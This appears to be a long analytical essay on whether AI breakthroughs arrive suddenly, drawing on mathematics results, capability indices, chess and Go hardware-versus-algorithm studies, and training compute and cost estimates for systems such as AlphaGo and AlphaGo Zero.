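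Alpöge and Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and Alpöge released it on 20 November. Rubinstein (2026) notes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis. Alpöge wrote it in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

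Nobody could read a proof that long in a day, but volunteers could check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on 21 November. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library. Dozens of people ran the code and got the same output, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted every step. Understanding the proof is taking longer. A 265-page working guide that Rubinstein released the next day still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove itself.

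### Steady scores and sudden results

Nobody can say how many years ahead of trend the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came, because there was no scale of partial success. To see whether the ability of AI systems jumped, we need a measure that connects the easy tests with the hard ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by a research group that tracks AI progress, builds such a scale from several sets of mathematics problems. It estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together, using the formula

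P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where P is the chance that a model solves a question, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Because two tests have some models in common, their questions can share one scale even if one test is far harder.

Progress on this scale sped up with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. They brought a one-off gain in late 2024, followed by a trend about two to three times as steep as before. Several accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate of growth. The data end in April 2026, before the best-known results.

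By the same formula, a steady rise in ability can produce a burst of solved problems. Suppose there are 1,000 open problems of equal difficulty, with a = 1, and a series of models whose ability rises by two units each year. A model six units below the problems' difficulty would solve about two of them. The next three models would solve about 18, 119 and 500, with the last one's ability equal to the difficulty. All of these problems could have been open for decades, so the first capable system can attempt the whole backlog at once.

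Real problems vary in difficulty, which should spread their solutions over a longer period. It is therefore somewhat surprising that the Riemann hypothesis was resolved only six months after the unit distance conjecture. Perhaps problems rank differently in difficulty for AI than for people, or perhaps the unreleased models behind some of these results improved faster than the public ones. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) considers AI systems already superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, and compares the effect on mathematicians with AlphaGo's effect on Go professionals.

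The announcements also don't show how often AI succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Even with 722 papers, we can't calculate a success rate without knowing the number of attempts. The cost and the amount of human guidance are often unknown too, and a solution may rely heavily on previously published results.

To measure a success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. The systems had a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. This is compatible with the announced results, because Bloom had chosen the problems for their interest and difficulty, and the companies could use unreleased models, larger budgets and the help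 of mathematicians. But it does show that a public model working alone could still solve very few such problems while others were announcing hundreds of solutions.

The evidence from mathematics is therefore mixed. Test scores rose fairly regularly, with one clear acceleration in late 2024, and the famous results came close together. Steadily improving ability explains part of why they did, but no public test measured the internal models that produced the most important proofs, so their ability may have jumped late.

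### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models now do many kinds of work, so progress in one subject may not represent AI as a whole. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an attempt to combine nearly 40 tests into a single number. The units have no natural meaning, but for scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before that. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the previous record was 169 and that the new score was above the earlier trend for reasoning models, though it is "just one data point".

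The size of this lead depends on which trend one extends.

| Earlier trend | Expected score, November 2026 | Lead of Claude Fable 5.2 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, from September 2024 | 168 | 6 points | 0.4 |
| Earlier models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 146 | 28 points | 4 |

Claude Fable 5.2's score came about five months ahead of the recent trend. That lead is small compared with those of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 2, and it is close to the limit of what chance could explain, since Epoch AI gave a 90% range of about 164 to 174 for a new record at that date. The score was about four years ahead of the older trend, but most of that lead built up gradually over two years of faster progress, so crediting it to one model would be misleading.

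Even the five months are uncertain. Lee's earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, but by November the score was 169. This three-point revision is half the size of the new model's lead. Epoch had also just changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average, while the trend line came from the old method.

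A merged index can also hide large differences between subjects. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra had an overall index of 166, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points lower overall but scored higher in software engineering, at 167. If one subject jumped while the others stayed the same, the index would rise only modestly.

Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the choice of tests. Of the four measures that Epoch AI examined in April 2026, the three that accelerated were mostly about mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on millions of automatically graded attempts. The fourth, an index based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. However, the index covers only about a year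 before reasoning models appeared, which is too short to rule out a change of pace.

AI may be progressing at yet another rate on work that has no automatic checks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office. None, including the two with the highest scores on the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

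## Separating faster computers from better algorithms

Ratings and test scores show how fast a field improved, but not how much of the improvement came from faster computers rather than better programs. Some researchers have tried to separate the two by statistically analyzing historical records. Others have run experiments that changed the program but kept the hardware fixed, or the reverse. For chess, estimates of how much of the improvement came from hardware range from about a third to about 90%.

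### Regressions on chess and Go

Thompson and colleagues collected the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and of Go programs since 1990, together with the computing power each program used. For each game they fitted a line of the form

Elo = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Here b is the number of rating points associated with a tenfold increase in compute. It came to 242 for chess and 246 for Go. The two figures are close partly because the Go ratings are in European points. On DeepMind's scale, the Go figure would be about 570.

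According to the regressions, compute explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go. "Variation explained", usually written R², measures how close the programs lie to the line:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the average rating)

R² would be 100% if every program lay exactly on the line, and zero if compute didn't help predict a program's rating. The typical distance from the line was about 180 points in chess and 400 in Go, so two Go programs with the same compute could easily differ by several hundred points.

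In chess, compute grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. At 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, that growth corresponds to 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year. By this calculation, hardware accounts for 90% of progress in chess, leaving less than four points a year for everything else.

For Go the same calculation depends on which growth figure one uses, because the paper contains several. Its regression table gives 0.29 a year, or almost a doubling. Elsewhere the paper puts the total growth since 1990 at a hundred billion-fold, and in another place at 390 million-fold. At 0.29 a year, compute grows 390 million-fold in about 30 years, so those two figures agree. A hundred billion-fold in 30 years would mean 0.37 a year and predict a gain of 90 Elo points annually, more than the 84 that Go programs actually gained. The lower figure is therefore more plausible,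 and it gives 246 × 0.29 = 71 points a year, or 85% of the total. Even this is rough, since the average of 84 points starts in the 1970s and the compute data start in 1990. (The chess figures conflict too. The paper gives total growth of a hundred million-fold in one place and 140-fold in another, and only the first is close to 38% a year.)

Compute growth is thus associated with 85% of yearly progress in Go, although compute explains only 49% of the variation in programs' strength. Ratings and compute rose together over the decades, but at any given time programs on similar hardware differed widely in strength.

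### Two causes that rise together

Neither percentage measures how much progress compute caused. Suppose that a game program gains 100 points a year, that its compute grows tenfold every four years, and that half of the gain comes from better software. On a chart of rating against compute, every version lies on a line that rises 400 points per tenfold increase in compute. R² is 100%, so compute appears to account for all the progress, but its true effect is only 200 points per tenfold increase. Compute and software never changed separately in these data, so no statistical method can separate their effects.

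The chess figures come close to this situation. Suppose that compute had no effect on ratings at all, and that both simply rose over the years, each with its own unrelated ups and downs. The regression would still give a slope of about

(37.6 / 0.14) × 0.88 = 236 points per tenfold increase

which is almost the slope that Thompson and colleagues found. (The 0.88 is the share of the variation in compute that the calendar year explains.) We know from experiments that faster computers do make chess programs stronger, such as the tests in which Belle played itself at different depths. The regression adds very little to that knowledge.

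Thompson and colleagues accept that two rising trends can be correlated without one causing the other, and they rely mainly on engineers' experiments to argue that compute causes the gains. They also ran a stricter check, comparing the change in rating from one program to the next with the change in compute. In Go, ten times more compute still went with a gain of 209 points. In chess the gain fell to 93 points, with a margin of error that includes zero, and changes in compute explained only 3% of the variation. The check may be too strict, because programmers can need years to make full use of new hardware. The chess data also look unreliable, with a typical error of 1,767 points, more than half the distance between a beginner and the best program.

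Chess poses a further difficulty because compute is measured in positions examined per second. A programmer who makes the same computer generate moves twice as fast doubles this number, so some software progress counts as compute.

Grace instead estimated total progress and subtracted the approximate effect of faster hardware. Across the six areas in the report, algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware did, or between a third and a half of the total, with chess and Go near a half. Grace calls the chess estimates very noisy, but they are still more credible than the 90% figure because they draw on measurements of how extra speed affects a given program.

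Thompson and colleagues' weakest regression is the one for protein structure. They reviewed about 200 papers and found usable compute figures for only five systems, including both versions of AlphaFold. Ten times more compute was associated with 6.7 more points on the 100-point GDT scale, and compute explained 87% of the variation. But the figure for the first AlphaFold is a guess (four times the compute of a similar program), and AlphaFold 2 had a new design as well as more compute.

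The paper's appendix contains a better test. The Rosetta@home project, which uses volunteers' computers, ran one program with increasing amounts of compute to try more candidate structures for each protein. On the hardest proteins, ten times more compute raised the score by 0.3 points according to the results table, or by 3% according to the text. Both are well below 6.7. Most of the difference between the five systems therefore probably came from better methods, or from training compute, which the Rosetta test did not vary.

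### A modern chess program on an old computer

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, kept the program fixed and varied the computer's speed. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but nobody has yet written the program. Hippke took Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016, and limited the number of positions it could examine, which has the same effect as slowing the computer. It played 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older programs. Hippke then matched each speed to real computers and concluded that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 on a 486 PC from 1994. Thompson and colleagues cite this estimate.

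A year later Hippke repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using measured speeds of Stockfish on old PCs instead of general processor ratings. The date when Stockfish on a home computer would have reached Kasparov's level moved to 1997, the year IBM needed 480 special chips to do it. Hippke considers this version closer to reality. Programs of the time reached that level on ordinary PCs in about 2006, so better software was worth roughly ten years of hardware progress at that level.

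The second study also measured how much the program lost each time its compute was halved. Some of the results are below, converted to points gained per tenfold increase in compute.

| Positions per move | Rating | Gain per tenfold increase, from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1903 | – |
| 17,100 | 2439 | 890 |
| 136,500 | 2977 | 600 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 250 |
| 17.5 million | 3302 | 80 |

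Extra compute helps a weak version of a program a great deal and a strong version very little, so no single figure, such as 200 or 242 points, describes this curve. The historical record looks straighter than the curve of any one program, probably because programmers kept writing new programs that could make use of the next generation of computers.

By these results, Stockfish needed to examine about 80,000 positions per move to reach Kasparov's level, while Deep Blue examined about 23 billion in three minutes. Compute fell by less than the number of positions did, because software takes much longer to examine each position than Deep Blue's chips did, but a better program clearly didn't need most of Deep Blue's search.

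Hippke's date is uncertain by several years. Stockfish's ratings come from rating lists for chess programs, which may not match the human scale on which Kasparov was rated 2850. Old PCs also had little memory. An expert could have made Stockfish faster by adapting it to a 1997 processor.

Stockfish 8 would have been hard to write in 1997, even for someone with all the right ideas. Its developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games on modern computers, and they keep the changes that help. Part of what looks like progress in software therefore depended on the faster hardware used to develop it.

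### An old program on a new computer

The reverse experiment is harder because an old program may lose every game, which shows that the gap is large but gives no way to measure it. Hippke first matched Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against a current Stockfish, and Rebel lost all 1,000 games.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) compares Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. A good home processor of 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as one of 2013. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the compute of Stockfish 13 to play equally well, so the faster hardware was not enough for it to match the newer version.

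With eight times more compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points. Hippke compared this gain with the gap between the two versions, which was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the developers' tests, and concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50% of progress. The developers' figure is higher because rating gaps come out larger when versions of the same program play each other.

This calculation probably overstates hardware's contribution. The 379 points seem to be the gap between the versions at equal speed, since 32 times more compute was enough to close it. The gain from hardware is then added to that gap, so moving from the old program on the old computer to the new program on the new one would bring 189 + 379 = 568 points, a third of them from hardware. The compute figures also suggest that hardware contributed less than the better program, since an eightfold increase is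 three doublings and a 32-fold increase is five. But Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, and the result may differ at tournament speed.

### Why the answer changes with the target

Christiano had asked for these experiments, and offered prizes of up to $10,000 for them, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). The article distinguishes three sources of progress: bigger computers, better software, and software better adapted to bigger computers. A programmer in 1995 had no reason to design for a machine a thousand times faster. Christiano proposed measuring the third source by finding how little compute a new program needs to beat an old one running on the old machine, and how much an old program needs to beat a new one running on the new machine.

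Using Hippke's data, Christiano compared Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995. Christiano chose Stockfish 8 because later versions contain a neural network, whose training took a large amount of compute that did not exist in 1995. A team with modern software could have won the 1995 championship with about a fiftieth of the compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning to far less than a thousandth. By this measure, hardware improved several times as much as software.

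If the target is the level of 2015 instead, software looks much more important, because a program from 1995 could hardly reach that level on any computer. This is because the curve flattens, as in Hippke's measurements, and in this invented example it flattens earlier for an old program than for a new one.

| Target rating | Compute the old program needs | Compute the new program needs | Saving from better software |
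|---|---|---|---|
| 2300 | 10 | 1 | 10 times |
| 2500 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 times |
| 2700 | Cannot reach it | 100 | Unlimited |

For the same two programs, the saving in computation is tenfold, a hundredfold or not finite, depending on which row's playing level is used. Kasparov's level is the relevant one for estimating how much less computation Deep Blue's victory could have needed. Software plays a much larger role at today's level, which is the relevant one for explaining why programs are now hundreds of points stronger than any human. This difference in level partly explains why Christiano's result differs from the one for Stockfish 3 and 13, although the two comparisons also cover different decades.

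### AlphaGo with parts removed

Silver and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their own program, AlphaGo. In one set, they removed parts of the program while keeping the hardware at 48 processors and 8 graphics chips and the time limit at five seconds per move.

| Parts in use | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2,890 |
| No value network | 2,416 |
| No playouts | 2,177 |
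| No policy network | 2,077 |
| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, without search | 1,517 |
| Playouts only | 1,457 |

AlphaGo's rating fell by 813 points without the policy network and by 474 without the value network. The value network had the fewest useful predecessors of any part, yet removing it lowered the rating least, because playouts could partly replace it. Removing both networks lowered the rating by 1,433 points, more than the two separate losses combined.

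In the last row, AlphaGo without its networks is about 470 points weaker than Crazy Stone, which used 32 processors and no graphics chips. Plenty of hardware was therefore not enough to make the older kind of search strong. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older method, because AlphaGo's playouts used less hand-written Go knowledge than those of the best earlier programs.

### AlphaGo on less hardware

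In the other set of tests, the whole program ran on different machines, with two seconds per move. The versions below all used 40 search threads or more, except the one with 64 chips, which used 12. (A thread is one of several parts of the search that run at the same time.)

| Processors | Graphics chips | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
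| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

Brundage argued that AlphaGo's lead owed much to hardware, citing the first row, where its rating is not far above those of Crazy Stone and Zen. Brundage could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 processors, although Facebook's darkforest used 64 graphics chips in its largest form. Brundage thought a fair assessment would compare programs with similar hardware, training data and staff. AlphaGo set the record for the best result with a huge budget, which is separate from the record for the best result with a small one.

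This is a good reason not to compare the largest AlphaGo directly with Crazy Stone, but the first row is a poor basis for judging the algorithm. With one graphics chip, AlphaGo was still rated 252 points above Crazy Stone, an expected score of 81%, although it had two seconds per move and Crazy Stone had five. A second chip added 557 points, twice as much as the increase from 8 chips to 280. The single chip was probably a bottleneck, since 40 threads had to wait for it. With two chips, AlphaGo was about 800 points stronger than Crazy Stone.

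The two-chip version also gives a better idea of how far ahead of trend the program was. The earlier calculation started from 1,900 points in 2012 and added 200 points a year. By that method, the two-chip version was about one year ahead in 2015, while the version that beat Fan Hui was three years ahead. On this estimate, hardware accounted for about two of those three years.

Brundage also concluded from the hardware tests that the range of human skill must be narrow compared with what hardware can add, because more hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. If DeepMind had started the project 10 or 20 years later, the same algorithms might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step, while 10 or 20 years earlier they would not have been enough. By this argument, the date of a project can determine how sudden its success looks, even if its methods are the same.

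The tests don't count the hardware that DeepMind used to train the networks. DeepMind used 50 graphics chips for about three weeks to train the first policy network, for a day to improve it through self-play and for a week to train the value network. That adds up to about 1,450 chip-days, and the version that played with one graphics chip benefited from all of that training.

### Training compute and KataGo

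AlphaGo Zero is the strongest counterexample to the idea that faster hardware during play explains the progress. It used a twelfth as many of Google's chips as the version that had played Lee Sedol, and beat it. Its strength came from training, in which it searched more than a trillion positions across its self-play games, at about 200 moves a game and 1,600 positions a move. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), DeepMind used 5,000 chips for several days, or about 41 chip-years, for the main Go run of its successor, AlphaZero.

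Wu then showed that most of this training compute was avoidable. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero for Go, trained on 2,000 graphics chips for about two weeks, or 74 chip-years. Wu's program, KataGo, became stronger than ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 chips of the same type, or 1.4 chip-years. KataGo won 60 to 64% of the games in each of three 400-game matches between the two. If chips double in speed every two years, this roughly 50-fold saving equals about 11 years of hardware progress.

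Wu measured the value of KataGo's main techniques by removing each from a shorter training run.

| Technique | Increase in training time without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting who will own each point of the board, and the final score | 1.65 times |
| Giving the network summaries of the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Inputs and shortcuts specific to Go | 1.55 times |
| Mixing long and short searches | 1.37 times |
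| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then removing the bad ones from the training examples | 1.25 times |

The largest saving came from better feedback. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result doesn't show where the mistake was. A network that also predicts the owner of every point gets a large error in that corner and can learn from it directly.

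Many quick games are best for teaching KataGo's network to estimate the winner, because each game provides only one result to learn from, but learning to choose good moves requires long searches. KataGo therefore searched thoroughly on a quarter of its moves and briefly on the rest, and trained only on positions from the thorough searches.

The six factors multiply to a saving of 9.1 times, well short of 50. Wu thinks the short tests understate the techniques, several of which were becoming more useful as training went on, and attributes part of the remaining difference to how the teams built their systems. Two of the factors, 1.65 and 1.55, came from knowledge of how Go works and could not transfer directly to most other problems. Together they gave a saving of about 2.6 times, which is about 43% of the total measured in doublings, and the general techniques gave 3.6. Even the general techniques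 may need adjustment. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that the best division of compute between more games and deeper searches may differ between chess and Go.

KataGo's developers went on to train it with much more compute. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that its later networks had trained for more than 15,000 chip-days, almost 30 times the 513 of the first run. More efficient training made further training worthwhile, which is another reason why algorithms tend to improve as compute increases.

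### Exchanging training for playing compute

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far compute used in training can replace compute used during play. The experiments used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training, and had them play hundreds of millions of games against each other.

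On the 9-by-9 board, ten times more training compute allowed a program to reach the same strength with about 15 times less playing compute. This trade-off held until the program no longer searched ahead at all. If training a program takes 1,000 units of compute and each move takes 15, a program with ten times more training would use 10,000 units for training but only one per move. After about 640 moves, the savings would equal the extra 9,000 units spent on training. Heavy training therefore suits a program that will play millions of games, while for a single match it may take less compute overall to train less and play on a larger machine.

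A commenter on Christiano's article reports that KataGo, for example, ranks at 5 dan on an online server when it runs on one processor core with a single playout per move. The best programs before AlphaGo needed large searches to reach a similar level. In a test at fixed playing hardware, all of this gain looks like better software, although training compute produced much of it. The regression for Go has the same weakness, because it measures the speed of a program's computers but not how long they spent on training.

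Jones also found that a network with too little training compute played no better than at random. Past a threshold, strength rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute until play was perfect. Each step up in board size raised the threshold about fourfold and the compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold. So a team whose compute grew steadily would see no progress for a while and then rapid improvement, without any new idea. Jones saw no sudden spikes during the improvement, but cautions that this might be a peculiarity of Hex and its simple rules.

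Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago, though results from such small games may not carry over exactly to Go. If the same law held for Go, DeepMind could have made AlphaGo Zero stronger with the same training compute by using a network up to a hundred times as large. But a larger network takes longer to evaluate each position, which is a serious disadvantage when a program has only seconds per move.

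### Language models and gains that depend on scale

The same problem arises with language models as with chess programs, because their developers improved the methods while increasing the compute. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms reduced the training compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In 2025 Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues tried to reproduce this figure by removing important innovations from small models, much as Wu had done with KataGo, but they could account for a factor of less than ten. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of ten, which left most of the supposed progress unexplained.

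The researchers found much of the missing gain when they compared models of different sizes. Around 2017 developers began to replace LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time, with transformers, which process all the words together. The advantage of transformers grew with training compute. If the factor a method saves doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, a method that saves nothing at one scale (a factor of 1) saves a factor of 64 at a scale a million times larger. With such effects included, the researchers could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the change to transformers.

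For small models, algorithms had therefore improved far more slowly than the earlier estimate implied. The large gains needed both the transformer and the growth in compute, so there is no single correct way to divide the gains between them. The 6,930 figure also relies on extending trends from experiments to much larger models, so a modest error in their slope would change it considerably.

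## How much money, staff and hardware each project had

Faster hardware and better algorithms both cost money, so a jump in performance may just reflect a jump in spending. This seems most likely for AlphaGo. Brundage estimates that its team had 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two for Facebook's darkforest, and considers the effort more comparable to Deep Blue or Watson than to any earlier Go program.

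### The four cases compared

In this table, "est." marks an estimate. The developers or their companies reported the other figures.

| Project | Years of work | Core staff | Hardware | Cost or funding | Earlier or rival system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 12 | A few engineers | 30 processors, 480 chess chips | – | Commercial programs on a single PC |
| Stanley, 2005 | About 1 | About 30 (est., from the authors of the team's paper) | Three computers with laptop processors | $2 million prize; cost unknown | Navlab 5, 1995: two researchers on the road |
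| Waymo, 2009 to 2026 | 17 | Thousands (est.) | Thousands of cars (est.) | Over $11 billion from investors by 2024 | Cruise: over $10 billion |
| Watson, 2011 | 4 | About 20 | 2,500–3,000 processor cores | – | PIQUANT: four people for six years |
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | About 2 (est.) | 15–20 (est.) | 1,202 processors, 176 graphics chips | $35,000 for the final training (est.) | darkforest: one or two people (est.), up to 64 graphics chips |
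| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | About 2 more (est.) | – | 4 chips to play, over 5,000 to train (est.) | $3–35 million for training (est.) | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol: 48 chips to play |

IBM's technical papers on Deep Blue and Watson give no budgets, but staff time allows a rough comparison. If all 20 of Watson's researchers worked on it for four years, the project took 80 person-years, while PIQUANT took 24. AlphaGo took at most about 40 person-years before the match with Fan Hui. Its nearest competitor, a two-person project at Facebook, could have taken only two person-years in a year. AlphaGo took about half as much staff time as Watson but perhaps twenty times as much as Facebook's project, while Watson took little more than three times as much as PIQUANT.

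IBM probably spent more on salaries than on computing for Watson. Watson's experiments had used about 11 million processor-hours by 2010, which would cost $1.1 million at an assumed 10 cents an hour. At an assumed $200,000 each, 80 person-years of work would cost $16 million. DeepMind probably also spent more on salaries than on computing for the first AlphaGo. Training its final networks took about 35,000 chip-hours, or $35,000 at an assumed dollar an hour. Facebook could easily have paid that, so DeepMind's main advantage at this stage was its people and the experiments they could run, including failed ones.

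Self-driving cars cost far more. Waymo alone announced investments of about $3 billion in 2020, $2.5 billion in 2021 and $5.6 billion in 2024. Together these are more than 5,000 times DARPA's 2005 prize, though the teams in that race also had to pay for their own vehicles. The total excludes Alphabet's spending on the project before 2020. General Motors put more than $10 billion into Cruise, a competitor, and stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis in December 2024.

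A prize alone doesn't determine how much effort a problem attracts. DARPA's $2 million prize drew 195 teams, while the Ing Foundation offered more than $1 million for a strong Go program for over a decade without attracting a project on the scale of AlphaGo.

### How researchers estimate training compute and cost

Developers often don't publish how much compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. The first starts from the hardware:

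compute = number of chips × top speed of a chip × training time × utilisation

The first AlphaGo took about 1,450 chip-days to train. Graphics chips of the time could do 5 to 10 trillion operations per second, according to OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. In large training runs, chips typically achieve 30 to 50% of their top speed, a share called utilisation. At 33% utilisation, training AlphaGo would have taken 2 to 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI lists it at 3.8 × 10²⁰.

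The second method counts the operations directly:

compute = 3 × operations per evaluation × number of training examples

An evaluation is one pass of an example through the network. Learning from the example takes about twice as much calculation as the pass itself, so the formula multiplies by three. An example used ten times counts as ten examples. Epoch AI prefers this method when the details are available, because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation. For AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, OpenAI tried both methods, and the results differed by only 7%. Many other estimates are much less certain. Epoch AI's margin of error is a factor of three either way for its most reliable figures, and a factor of about 31 for its most speculative ones.

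Researchers estimate the cost of compute by multiplying chip-hours by a price, and the choice of price can change the answer tenfold. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* gives a figure of about $35 million for the computing power needed to repeat the program's experiments. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) also gets $35 million for the final training run, assuming Google paid the public rental price of $6.50 per chip-hour. That sum would rent about 5,600 chips for 40 days, which is plausible because DeepMind used 5,000 for AlphaZero. But Carey thinks Google paid only about a tenth of the rental price, so the final run probably cost around $3 million.

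Hassabis said that DeepMind had paid up to $35 million for the hardware on which it developed AlphaGo Zero. This figure is separate from the rental estimate of the same amount. Other projects used the same hardware, so only part of the price was spent on Go. Carey estimates an overall cost of $10 million, including experiments before the final run. None of these figures include salaries.

### AlphaGo Zero in the history of training compute

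OpenAI found in 2018 that training compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about tenfold a year, compared with every two years before 2012. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Self-play is well suited to using many chips because thousands of them can play separate games at the same time.

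Carey calculated that if the trend continued, a single experiment would cost $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google at the time, within about four years. The trend ended much sooner. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The largest model of 2022 in Epoch AI's table used about 17 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, whereas tenfold growth a year would have meant around 100,000 times as much.

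Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that the biggest AlphaGo systems had made growth in training compute look faster than it was. In their estimates for 123 important systems, training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. A separate group of very large systems, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, used 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of their time. Sevilla and colleagues identified this group by eye before choosing a statistical threshold to match, and they say they are not confident in the division.

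AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used unusually large amounts of compute even among these large systems. Among systems that had set a compute record since 2016, Sevilla and colleagues found that a steady exponential trend explained 66% of the variation with the two programs and 93% without them. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found that they were the first two systems above 10²³ FLOP, with more than ten times the compute of any earlier system. Nobody published another on that scale for about two years. Epoch AI left both programs out of a 2024 analysis of the largest systems. This raised its estimate of growth since 2018 from 3.3-fold to 4.2-fold a year, because later growth looks slower when measured from an unusually high starting point.

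Epoch AI's more recent table, which runs to September 2025, seems to contradict all of this. It lists AlphaGo Zero at only 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is about 1,400 times the figure for AlexNet and less than the figure for the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

The explanation is almost certainly self-play. In its 40-day run, AlphaGo Zero learned from 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or about 6.35 billion positions. One evaluation by its network takes about 34 billion operations, so the learning alone took

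3 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ × 6.35 × 10⁹ ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

which matches the figure in the table. But DeepMind also had to produce the 29 million games that the network learned from. With about 200 moves a game and 1,600 evaluations a move, this took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 500 times as much as the learning. OpenAI's figure, which Carey gives in another unit, works out at 1.6 × 10²³. The two agree within the factor of two to three that OpenAI allowed for error.

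| What the figure includes | AlphaGo Zero's training compute | Compared with AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Learning only | 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1,400 times |
| Learning and self-play | 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP | Over 300,000 times |

Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, it would have grown about 1,800-fold from AlexNet to October 2017. AlphaGo Zero was close to this trend excluding self-play and far above it including self-play. The figure that excludes self-play is useful for comparisons with language models, which learn from text that people had already written. Measuring what DeepMind spent requires including self-play, because its chips had to play those games.

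### The argument that effort explains the jump

Christiano said in the 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky that there had been "extremely little investment" in Go before DeepMind. When a field consists of a few people with small budgets, progress is slow partly because they can try so little. A company that arrives with twenty times the staff can make many years' worth of improvements at once. In a field where several companies already spend as much as they can justify, a newcomer cannot easily outspend them by that much, and somebody has probably already tried the obvious improvements.

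From the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero, training compute rose about 400-fold, while the program's lead over the earlier trend in Go grew from about three years to eleven. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the unusually large systems that began with AlphaGo to a "drastic departure in funding". They suggest that media attention may have justified the cost of AlphaGo Zero, while OpenAI could hope to earn back GPT-3's cost from customers. Publicity gives one company a reason to spend heavily on a game but gives its competitors little reason to do the same.

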